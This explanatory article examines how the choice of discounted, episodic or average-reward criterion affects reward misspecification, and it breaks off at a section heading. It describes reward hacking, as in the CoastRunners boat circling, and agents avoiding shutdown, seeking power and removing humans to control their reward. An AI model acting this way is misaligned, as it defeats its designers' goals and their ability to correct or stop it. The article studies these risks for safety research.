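# How the choice of optimality criterion changes the danger of reward misspecification

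## Proxy rewards and the ways of adding up reward over time

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it for games, robotics and self-driving cars, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the main tools for fine-tuning large language models. Anyone who sets up an agent has to choose a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and an optimality criterion, which combines those numbers over time into a single score for ranking ways of behaving. The criterion determines, for example, whether a reward of 10 now is better than a reward of 1 on each of the next twenty steps. Reward functions are often slightly wrong, and researchers disagree about how much the optimality criterion makes such errors worse.

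The best-known example of a wrong reward function comes from a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a computer game in which most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

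The agent learned to score very well, but the score was a poor measure of winning the race. In OpenAI's account, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei conclude that engineers frequently fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because it is hard to capture exactly what they want. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and notes that here it changed the best policy from racing to circling.

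The targets kept reappearing, so the agent could collect the mistaken reward for as long as the game went on. An agent that maximized only its next few points, or whose game stopped early, would have had less reason to stay in the lagoon. OpenAI's account omits how far ahead the agent counted reward and how long a game lasted, so we can't tell from it how much the optimality criterion contributed to the circling.

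### The two reward functions

Researchers usually model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the boat is, which targets are standing), a set of actions (steer left, accelerate), a reward function r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy from some starting state receives a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, one per step.

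The true reward is the reward function that specifies what the designer wants. The proxy reward is the reward function that the agent actually receives, and any difference between the two is reward misspecification. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies this distinction to the boat race, where the two rewards agree on most routes, but in the loop the true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is high. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and might reward average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so the proxy looks sensible, but this correlation breaks down once an agent optimises for speed.

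Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward, but papers define "badly" in different ways. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are any two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. This test is strict because it applies whether or not training would ever move from one of those policies to the other. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, and they define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy earns. The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.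 Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use the same definition in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

Both definitions compare policies by their scores, and a policy's score depends on the optimality criterion. The same two reward functions can therefore produce reward hacking under one criterion but not under another.

A "small error" could mean that the proxy and the true reward differ by at most some small amount ε in every state. Everitt and colleagues considered this assumption but did not adopt it because all their examples, including the boat race, violate it. An error could also be small in the sense that it affects only a few states, even if it is very large in those states.

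### Three optimality criteria

Most work in the field uses one of three criteria. In the formulas below, E is the expected value, the average over chance events in the environment and the policy.

- Discounted sum: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay.
- Episodic criterion: E[Σ rₜ], with t running from 0 to T − 1. This is the plain total over an episode of T steps. An episode can also end early, when the agent reaches a terminal state such as the finishing line.
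- Long-run average: the limit of (1/T) × E[Σ rₜ] as T grows without bound.

Adding up all the rewards works for a task that ends, such as a race. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, list tasks that do not end, including routing internet packets and controlling the temperature of a data centre. In such tasks, the total can grow to infinity for good and bad policies alike. Even a finite total can cause trouble when there is no deadline. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives an example in which the agent can claim a single reward in any round, and the reward is worth (k − 1)/k if claimed in round k. If there is a known last round, the best plan is to wait until then. If there is no last round, waiting another round always increases the reward, so an agent that reasons this way never collects anything.

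A hypothetical boat illustrates the three criteria. It earns a reward of 4 for hitting a large target on its first step, spends two steps in an empty channel, and then enters a lagoon where it earns 1 on every step forever. Its rewards are 4, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on.

With γ = 0.9, the large target contributes its full 4 and the lagoon adds 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 0.729/0.1 = 7.29, for a discounted sum of 11.29. Over an episode of ten steps, the boat collects the 4 and then seven rewards of 1, for a total of 11. The long-run average is 1, because the effect of the 4 shrinks as the number of steps grows. The discounted sum depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.5 it falls to 4.25, and 94 per cent of that comes from the large target.

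A change of criterion can change which action is best, even when everyone agrees on the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, illustrates this with a small environment. The agent chooses once, at the start, among three routes. Each route gives no reward for some steps, then a constant reward on every step after that.

| Criterion | 2 per step, after 2 empty steps | 10 per step, after 5 empty steps | 11 per step, after 6 empty steps |
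|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 5 steps | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Long-run average | 2 | 10 | 11 |

Each criterion selects a different route. The settings within a criterion matter too. The routes that pay 10 and 11 tie at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909, so an engineer who raises γ from 0.90 to 0.92 gets a different choice from the agent. In an episode they tie at 16 steps. (Kaelbling and colleagues give the route that pays 10 as the best over 1,000 steps, which looks like a slip: it brings in 9,950, against 10,934 for the route that pays 11.)

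### How far ahead a discounted agent looks

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead a discounted agent looks. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Chen and colleagues relate it to the number of steps it takes for a reward's weight to halve, which is about 7 at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99.

Rewards beyond the "horizon" still count towards the discounted sum. At γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the first 100 steps. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a formula for the number of steps needed to come within a chosen distance of the full discounted sum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sum at γ = 0.99 is at most 100, and coming within 1 of the full sum takes 459 steps in the worst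 case.

Dewanto and Gallagher also explain when a discount factor describes something real. Suppose the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions, such as an engine failure or someone switching the robot off. The expected undiscounted reward up to that moment then equals the discounted sum, and the expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) steps. Discounting also belongs to the problem when the reward is money that earns interest. Often, though, an engineer adds γ only to keep the sum finite or the learning stable, and then its value corresponds to nothing in the task. It still limits what the agent can learn to do because, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out, for every effective horizon some task needs a longer one.

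### Gain and bias

The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward. Its bias is the total reward it collects above or below the gain before it settles into its long-run behaviour, which is the sum of the differences between each reward and the gain. The invented boat has a gain of 1, so the differences are 3, −1, −1 and then zeros, and its bias is 1.

These two numbers are enough to approximate the other criteria. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, write the total over T steps as

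total over T steps ≈ gain × T + bias,

a straight line with the gain as its slope and the bias as its intercept. For the boat this gives 10 + 1 = 11 over ten steps, which is exactly right because the boat has settled down by then. The discounted sum has a matching form,

discounted sum ≈ gain/(1 − γ) + bias,

with an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9 the formula gives 11 for a true value of 11.29, and at γ = 0.99 it gives 101 for a true value of 101.03.

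In both formulas, the horizon multiplies the gain but not the bias. A difference in gain of 0.01 per step adds up to only 0.1 over ten steps, but to 10 over a thousand and 100 over ten thousand. The policy with the lower gain would need a one-off advantage of the same size to match the other policy's total.

The long-run average leaves out the bias, so it cannot distinguish between two policies with equal gain, even if one collects far more reward at the start. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a refinement that uses the bias to break such ties. Blackwell optimality is a stricter standard, which requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1.

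The long-run average is awkward to apply to tasks that end. Such tasks are usually modelled with a final state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. Every policy that reaches this state has a gain of 0 and a bias equal to the total reward the agent collected on the way. A boat that finishes the race and stops therefore has a gain of 0 however large the prize, and it ranks below a boat that circles forever for 1 point per step. If the game restarts after each finish, the comparison changes because the boat that finishes earns the prize repeatedly.

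### The occupancy measure

Each criterion also amounts to a set of weights on states and actions. The occupancy measure of a policy is the weight that the criterion gives to each state and action under that policy. For the discounted sum, Laidlaw and colleagues define it as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γᵗ × 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}],

where t runs from 0 upwards and the term in braces is 1 whenever the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. In words, count the visits, discount each one by how late it comes, and scale the result so that all the weights add up to 1. The policy's score is then

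J = Σ μ(s, a) × r(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. Skalse and colleagues leave out the factor (1 − γ), as do Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, so that their weights add up to the effective horizon instead of to 1. At a fixed discount factor this has no effect on how policies rank. It does matter to anyone who compares scores across discount factors, because scores without the factor grow with the horizon even if the agent does nothing differently.

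The same construction works for the other two criteria. In an episode of T steps, the weight of a state and action is the expected number of visits divided by T. For the long-run average, the weight is the long-run fraction of time the agent spends taking that action in that state. The invented boat has only one available action in each place, so its weights fit in a small table.

| Place | Reward per step | When the boat is there | Weight, γ = 0.9 | Weight, γ = 0.99 | Weight, 10-step episode | Weight, long-run average |
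|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large target | 4 | first step | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Channel | 0 | second and third steps | 0.171 | 0.020 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Lagoon | 1 | every later step | 0.729 | 0.970 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Score (weights × rewards) | | | 1.129 | 1.010 | 1.1 | 1 |

Discounting gives more weight to early steps. At γ = 0.9, the first step carries 0.1 of the total weight and the tenth about 0.039. The ten-step episode gives each of its steps a weight of 0.1 and later steps none. Under the long-run average, no single step has any weight, so a state that the agent visits only a finite number of times has zero weight. Naik and colleagues call such a state transient. The large target and the channel are both transient. As γ rises towards 1, the discounted weights approach those of the long-run average. Dewanto and Gallagher derive this limit in general, and the columns for 0.9 and 0.99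 suggest it.

Because the score is a weighted sum of rewards, any error in the reward function is multiplied by the same weights. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 too high at the large target. The boat's score rises by 0.1 at γ = 0.9, by 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and not at all under the long-run average. If the proxy is 1 too high in the lagoon, the score rises by 0.729, 0.970 and 1, respectively.

### Three views

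Researchers differ over which optimality criterion makes an agent most sensitive to small errors in its reward function, and over whether the choice matters much. Some see long horizons as the danger, because an agent that optimises over many steps can find long plans that exploit an error. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) therefore train agents with short-sighted optimisation and use an overseer's far-sighted judgement to supply the reward. Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is the mistake in tasks that never end, and that engineers should maximise the average reward there. A third view is that the main problem is the reward function and the criterion is secondary. Its supporters can cite Skalse and colleagues, who found that when every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy can be safe from hacking only in trivial cases.

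## The view that longer horizons make small reward errors more dangerous

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2020 that a small error in a reward function can give an agent reason to do something catastrophic, while a small error in step-by-step approval is unlikely to. With approval feedback, an overseer scores each action as the agent takes it, and the agent learns to pick the action with the highest score. The agent ignores later scores, so its optimisation is myopic, with γ = 0. With ordinary reward feedback, the agent works out which actions lead to high rewards later.

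Shah's main reason was that simple reward functions tend to favour the same intermediate goals, known as convergent instrumental subgoals. An agent that stays switched on and controls more resources can collect more of almost any reward. An approval score favours these goals only if the overseer thinks pursuing them is right. Shah also pointed to the long list of agents that had exploited faulty reward functions, and argued that a person scoring each action in the boat race wouldn't have approved of driving in circles.

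The horizon matters because a plan to gain control usually earns less reward at first. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step by doing its job. It could instead spend fifty steps earning nothing to reach a state where, because of an error, the proxy reward is 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the job has a discounted return of 5 and the detour 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the job has a return of 50 and the detour 60.5, so the agent takes the detour.

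### The dispute over approval

Shah was replying to Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, who saw little benefit in myopic training. Ngo objected that a myopic agent does nothing useful unless the approval score already includes an estimate of each action's consequences. The overseer then has to predict those consequences, which takes a lot of work. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned from a simple reward for winning. Ngo thought it would have arrived years or decades later if someone had needed to understand the merits of each move beforehand.

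Prediction also brings the bad incentives back. If an overseer approves of actions to the extent that they lead to more berries, the agent learns to do whatever leads to more berries, and that includes gaining power. Ngo backed this up with an equivalence. Write M(s, a) for the approval of action a in state s, and define a reward function

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Suppose an action gets an approval of 5 and the best action in the next state gets 4. At γ = 0.9 the reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. A far-sighted agent adds the discounted value of the next state, 3.6, and arrives at 5 again, so it makes the same choices as the myopic agent. One reply was that this equivalence covers too much. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, even a policy that someone generated at random, and random policies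 don't generally seek power.

Shah responded to the berry example by saying that an overseer who sees the agent trying to take over the world to get berries will disapprove, and the agent will stop. Ngo replied that an overseer who notices this could just as well punish it through the reward. Shah thought people were better at giving approval than rewards, and hoped to make the overseer more capable than the agent. One way to do this is debate, in which a second AI system helps a judge evaluate the first one's output. Shah accepted that an overseer less capable than the agent would probably have to judge actions by their consequences.

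Ngo doubted that even a capable overseer would be safe from manipulation. His example was an agent that writes a bestselling novel, receives approval one paragraph at a time, and plans to fill the novel with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, and the predicted propaganda manipulates it. Ngo argued that an overseer whose predictions were too vague for this to happen also couldn't train an agent to build a rocket, because it couldn't tell which nuts and bolts the rocket would need months later.

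Ngo's position supports Shah's on one point. If agents can raise their own feedback signal at certain steps, far-sighted agents have reason to seek out those steps, but myopic agents don't. Ngo thought this unlikely to matter in training, because an agent would hardly stumble on a way to alter its training code.

The two also measured errors differently. Ngo pointed out that a small flaw in the process that produces approval, such as an overseer's gullibility, can distort the approval of many actions. Another participant suggested that independent mistakes in separate judgements would be harmless, but that a wrong conclusion about human values could be as bad as a faulty reward if it fed into many later judgements. That seems right, so Shah's claim applies only to overseers whose mistakes are mostly unrelated. Farquhar and colleagues later built a training method on the same basic idea.

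### Power as a range of options

Shah's argument depends on the claim that most reward functions favour gaining power. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

They begin with visit distributions. A visit distribution is the occupancy measure for states alone, without the scaling factor (1 − γ). An agent has more options in a state if it can choose among more visit distributions from there. Their measure of power, which they write in capitals, is

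POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can obtain from state s under reward function R, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the number from growing with the horizon.

Their main example is a small graph with eight states. From the start, the agent has three choices:

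- It can enter a terminal state and stay there forever.
- It can go left, through an entrance, to a pair of states. It can stay in one of them but can occupy the other only every second step.
- It can go right, through another entrance, to a pair of states, and it can stay in either.

If the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, POWER takes these values:

| State | Options from there | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ near 1 |
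|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | stay | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left pair (the state that allows staying) | stay or alternate | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Right pair (either state) | stay in either or alternate | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A uniform random draw between 0 and 1 has an average of 1/2, and the larger of two such draws has an average of 2/3. On the left, an agent that prefers the second state can be in it only half the time. This limit hardly matters to an agent that counts only the next step, so the left and right pairs are equal when γ is near 0 and move apart as γ rises.

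The horizon also affects where the agent goes. With γ = 0 it moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward, and each of the three choices is best a third of the time. Under the long-run average, the rewards at the entrances no longer affect the choice, and on this graph the agent goes to the terminal state 24 per cent of the time, left 29 per cent and right 47 per cent.

### The theorem on average reward

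Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise average reward. They compare sets of long-run behaviours. Each behaviour is described by the fraction of time the agent spends in each state. Suppose one set contains a copy of another with the states relabelled, and neither set shares states with the remaining behaviours that could be uniquely best. Then, for most reward functions, the best behaviour is at least as likely to be in the larger set.

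A corollary is that, for most reward functions, staying in any one state forever is not the best long-run behaviour. Because an agent can't leave a terminal state, an average-reward agent tends to avoid entering one at all. Researchers often use a terminal state to represent shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run behaviours available. Most possible reward functions for the game therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble its usual score.

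The permutations of a reward function assign the same numbers to the states in different orders. In these results, a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, it strictly holds under at least as many permutations as it is strictly reversed. In the eight-state graph, a reward function that gives 1 in one state and 0 in the others has eight permutations. Four put the reward in the left or right pair, so an average-reward agent should avoid the terminal state. One puts it in the terminal state. The other three put it at the start or in an entrance, which the agent visits only once, so the agent is indifferent.

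Turner and colleagues also prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount factor, so this kind of result doesn't strictly need a long horizon. But that proof requires an exact symmetry that few environments have, while the average-reward theorem applies to many more. They also show that an action that strictly increases POWER under the average criterion still does so when the discount factor γ is close to 1, but they leave the corresponding result about optimal actions to future work. They conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

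### Objections to the theorems

A permutation of a reward function is usually very different from the original, so these theorems don't show that small errors are dangerous. Suppose the true reward in the eight-state graph is 1 in the terminal state and 0.5 everywhere else, because the designer wants the agent to shut down. A proxy reward that is off by at most 0.2 in each state still makes shutdown the best choice at every discount factor. But four permutations of this reward favour avoiding shutdown and only one favours shutdown. The theorems apply to true rewards as well as proxies, and if the true reward favours staying on, an agent that avoids shutdown isn't hacking its reward.

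Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that giving every permutation equal weight is a choice and that designers try to write good reward functions. They answer that it may still be hard to find the permutations that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems do give a reason to expect that a badly wrong proxy will lead to behaviour that favours survival. How wrong the proxy has to be depends on the margin between the best policy and other policies under the true reward.

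Another objection, which the paper itself acknowledges, is that trained agents rarely follow optimal policies. An appendix gives an example of how much this can matter. An agent can go left, where it will easily find two final states, or right, where there are three, but two of those three each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. A learner that hasn't found the two rare actions has 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right, so for this learner going left is the power-seeking move.

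Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems to a wide range of decision procedures that he calls retargetable, because changing their parameters can redirect them towards other outcomes. He observes that useful training processes often have this property, and proves that a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake. This weakens the objection about optimality, but the result still counts across all the settings a designer might have chosen, so it doesn't show that a permutation amounts to a small error.

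In an online discussion of the paper, a critic offered a counterexample with five states in a row. In each state the agent can stay or move forward, and the last state represents shutdown. Staying in the first state preserves the most options, but with random rewards that state is the best only a fifth of the time, so most reward functions favour moving on. Turner replied that the theorem still holds for where the agent ends up, since the last state is also best only a fifth of the time. It doesn't cover the first move, because an agent that moves forward and an agent that waits can still reach many of the same states. The paper includes a similar case, in which moving to a state with a POWER of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3 and moving to a state with a POWER of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

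The same critic described a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. No policy can then reach a particular final board with certainty, so the long-run behaviours of a living player contain no copy of being dead, and the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues accept in the paper that irregular randomness can break the symmetry they need. They also claim that optimal policies for a robot in a room with a vase tend not to break the vase. The critic objected that every reward function favouring an intact vase has a mirror image favouring a broken one. Turner then made the narrower claim that most agents won't break the vase immediately, because they can always break it later, though they may well do so eventually.

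After these exchanges, the theorem still holds for environments with a clear choice between shutdown and many other possible futures. It is weaker evidence about messy, random environments, and the paper cautions that its results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Agents that plan far ahead

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues make a related argument about agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it gets the chance. Testing is unlikely to reveal this, because a test of whether a system would escape human control might give it the opportunity to do so, as CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the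 Berkeley research centre where Cohen is a fellow, explains. Cohen and colleagues would therefore ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. A later proposal, *Position* (2025), would regulate AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

In this argument, the proxy reward can be correct in every situation the designers planned for. It differs from the true reward only in states where the agent controls its own reward signal. The error affects few states, but the agent can collect the extra reward for as long as it keeps control, so a long horizon makes those states very attractive. Whether a real agent could reach them remains open, and Cohen and colleagues limit their proposal to systems capable enough for that question to arise.

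Cohen and two co-authors had earlier designed BoMAI, a theoretical agent that avoids the incentive through an episodic criterion. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), BoMAI works inside a closed room and comes to believe that it will get no more reward once the door opens. It then has nothing to gain from power in the outside world, however well it could plan to get it. The paper contrasts BoMAI with AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward without such a limit and would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its own reward.

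The proof shows that BoMAI becomes unambitious in the limit, as it learns. The paper offers only informal arguments about the period before that, such as the suggestion that human mentors could teach it about the door early on. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) reaches the same conclusion, and both papers describe the design as impractical. BoMAI is evidence for putting a firm end to the agent's rewards. A low discount factor is different because a discounted agent could still pursue a large enough reward outside the room.

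### Short horizons and inaccurate models

Research on planning offers another reason to prefer short horizons. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate how their environment works from limited data and then plan as if the estimate were correct. Performance is measured with one discount factor, γ_eval, but the agent can plan with a different one, γ. When the agent's model is inaccurate, shortening the planning horizon by setting γ below γ_eval can improve performance, even as measured with γ_eval.

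Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this overfitting as behaviour that exploits errors in the model. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, explain that such errors accumulate along a planned trajectory, so a shorter plan accumulates fewer.

Jiang and colleagues' own explanation is based on how many policies can look optimal. They hold the reward function fixed and let the transition probabilities vary in every possible way. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the best immediate reward in each state can be optimal, assuming there are no ties. As γ rises, more policies can become optimal for some set of transition probabilities, and none that already could be are ruled out. With |S| states and |A| actions, the number of possibly optimal policies eventually reaches at least |A|^(|S| − 2), as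 long as the best available reward isn't the same in every state. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

The proof that a policy optimal at a lower γ can also be optimal at a higher γ uses a slowed-down environment. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5, and the environment is changed so that on each step nothing happens with probability 8/9. An agent with γ = 0.9 in the slower environment ranks policies exactly as an agent with γ = 0.5 did in the original, so the same policy is still optimal.

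With fewer candidates, the agent has less chance of picking one that looks good only because of a quirk in its data. Jiang and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with the estimated model is at most

(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) × R_max + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² × √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)).

R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of samples for each state and action, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning γ. The first term is the loss from planning less far ahead than one should, and it falls to 0 as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from the inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

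With γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1, lowering the planning γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90 but cuts the factor 2/(1 − γ)² from 20,000 to 200. These numbers are too large to use directly, since the loss can't exceed 100. Arumugam and colleagues calculated the bound for random environments with ten states and two actions. The bound is lowest at γ = 0 below about 50,000 samples, at the full γ_eval above about 900,000, and at intermediate values only in between.

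The experiments show the effect much more clearly. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of the same size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short trajectories of data. An intermediate γ tended to work best, and the best value rose with the amount of data. Arumugam and colleagues reproduced this pattern, then left γ alone and made the agent plan for some random actions. This produced nearly the same pattern in reverse, with the best amount of randomness falling as the amount of data rose. The benefit therefore comes from restricting the agent's plans, and a shorter horizon is only one way to do that.

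Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, refine the analysis by measuring loss at the Blackwell threshold, γ_B, above which the optimal policies stop changing. They split the loss into bias, which comes from planning with a shorter horizon in a perfect model, and variance, which comes from the inaccurate model. Their bound is

κ × (γ_B − γ)/(1 − γ_B) × [f(d) + f(d̂)] + ε × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B),

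with f(d) = (d/2)/(1 − γ_B(1 − d/2)). Here κ is the largest difference in value between two states. The number d measures how differently the environment responds to the short-horizon policy and to the policy for γ_B, and d̂ does the same for policies planned in the true and the estimated model. The last term contains ε, the loss due to the inaccurate model at the planning γ itself.

If actions have little effect on what happens next, d and d̂ are small and a short horizon reduces performance only slightly. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current suggestions don't affect how later ones turn out. They also find support for short horizons when the agent can't observe the full state of its environment, which is common in practice.

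A systematic reward error stays the same however much data the agent collects, whereas estimation error comes from having too few samples. The estimation term in Jiang and colleagues' bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In Lefebvre and Durand's bound, d̂ and ε also go to 0 with more data, which removes the reason for planning with a short horizon. In the boat race, more experience would give the agent a better estimate of the points for hitting targets, but it would not correct the mistake of using those points as the reward.

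Jiang and colleagues' first bound assumes that the agent knows the true reward function. Their second allows the agent to estimate rewards from samples, and in their experiments the observed rewards have random noise around the correct average. Neither the bounds nor the experiments cover rewards that are wrong on average. Their count of policies also assumes a fixed reward function. They note that if the reward function could vary along with the transitions, every policy could be optimal at every γ. That includes γ = 0, where a myopic agent with a sufficiently wrong reward takes the wrong action straight away.

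## The view that discounting is itself a misspecification

An agent with a perfect reward function can still do the wrong thing if its discount factor is wrong. Suppose an action causes harm 1,000 steps later, and the reward function gives a penalty of 1,000 when the harm occurs. With γ = 0.99, the agent discounts this penalty to 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.04, when it decides whether to act. It will therefore cause the harm for any immediate reward above about 0.04. The designer could not find this problem by checking the reward function, because it correctly gives the full penalty at the right time.

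At γ = 0.999 the same cost weighs about 368, and at γ = 0.9999 about 905. Critics of discounting argue that a discount factor chosen for convenience gives the agent a preference for the near future that nobody wanted. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount factor artificial and ask whether it is ethical to run a suboptimal policy forever because someone specified the wrong criterion.

Replacing discounting with the long-run average helps if the harm recurs. Suppose the agent faces the same choice every 1,001 steps. It can take a shortcut that gives a reward of 1 now and −1,000 on the last step of the cycle, or refuse and get 0. With γ = 0.99 the shortcut is worth about 0.96, so the agent takes it every time and averages −0.998 per step. An average-reward agent refuses, as does a discounted agent with γ above about 0.993. But if the choice comes up only once in an endless task, both options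 have the same long-run average reward, so the average-reward agent is indifferent between them.

### Why discounted values may not rank policies

Naik and colleagues give an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes return to the start after five steps, going left earns an average of 0.2 per step and going right earns 0.4. An agent that maximizes discounted reward still goes left whenever the discount factor γ is below about 0.84.

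Proponents of this view object to discounting mainly because it often doesn't determine which of two policies is better. A discounted sum depends on the starting state, so each policy has a separate score for each state, and it may beat another policy from some states and lose from others. This causes no trouble in a small environment, because some policy is best from every state. Large problems require function approximation, in which a neural network or another compact formula replaces a full table of states and actions. Such a formula can't express every policy, and usually can't express the one that is best from every state. Among the policies it can express, generally none scores highest from every state.

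Giving each policy a single score requires deciding how much each state counts. One option is to count only the start state, but Naik and colleagues object that an agent that runs forever may never return there. They prefer to weight each state by the long-run fraction of time the policy spends in it. With these weights, the discount factor does not affect the ranking of policies.

### Averaging over the states a policy visits

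Let d(s) be this long-run fraction for state s, r(s) the expected reward there, and v(s) the discounted sum from s onwards. This sum consists of the next reward plus γ times the discounted sum from the next state:

v(s) = r(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s) v(s′).

Dewanto and Gallagher average both sides using the weights d(s). The average of r(s) is the gain. If the agent's state follows the distribution d now, its next state does too, so the average of v(s′) equals the average of v(s). This gives

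average of v = gain + γ × average of v,

and therefore

average of v = gain/(1 − γ).

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. An agent goes round a loop of three states, A, B and C, and receives a reward of 3 each time it moves from A to B, so its gain (average reward per step) is 1.

| γ | Discounted sum from A | From B | From C | Average, equal to gain/(1 − γ) |
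|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 | 100 |

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so at any discount factor this average ranks policies in the same order as the gain. This holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward. If the proxy is too high by e(s) in state s, the error adds Σ d(s)e(s)/(1 − γ) to the policy's score, and the same factor multiplies the true rewards. An agent that maximised this average would therefore hack the reward in the same way at γ = 0.5 as at γ = 0.999. Lowering γ would give no protection against errors in the reward function, contrary to the view that long horizons are the danger.

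### Where this result stops applying

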